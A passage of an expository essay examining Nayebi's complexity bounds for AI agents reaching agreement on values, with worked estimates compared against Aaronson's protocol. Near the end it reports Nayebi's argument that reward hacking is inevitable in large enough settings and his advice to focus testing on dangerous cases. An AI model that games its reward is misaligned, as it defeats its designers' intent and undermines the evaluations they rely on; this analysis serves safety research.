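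If each task has D possible states, the first stage takes on the order of N²D messages per task, because the agents have N partitions with at most D cells each and splitting a cell takes on the order of N messages. Unlike in Aaronson's protocol, the number of messages can depend on the number of states, and 40 bits of evidence are enough for about a trillion states. Nayebi proves that some dependence on D is unavoidable for one class of protocols that first establish a common prior in this way.

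For any protocol at all, he proves that in the worst case the agents must exchange at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits. He concludes that trying to give AI systems every human value is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list. The formula supports this only when there are very many values or agents. With 100 tasks, ten agents and ε = 0.01, it gives about 66,000 bits (leaving out a constant factor), or roughly eight kilobytes.

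Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power. For two agents with a common prior and one task, with ε and δ equal to 1/2, his bound on the number of basic operations has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one method, so a better method might need far fewer operations. Aaronson's bound for a similar case has only about 11,000 digits.

Random sampling also tends to miss rare events, which is a stronger reason for concern. If two agents' priors differ only about a state with a probability of one in a million, they need on the order of a million samples to find it. Nayebi argues that reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in ways its designers didn't intend, is therefore inevitable somewhere in a large enough set of situations. His proof concerns agents who sample without knowing where to look, so he recommends focusing tests on situations where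 mistakes would be most dangerous.
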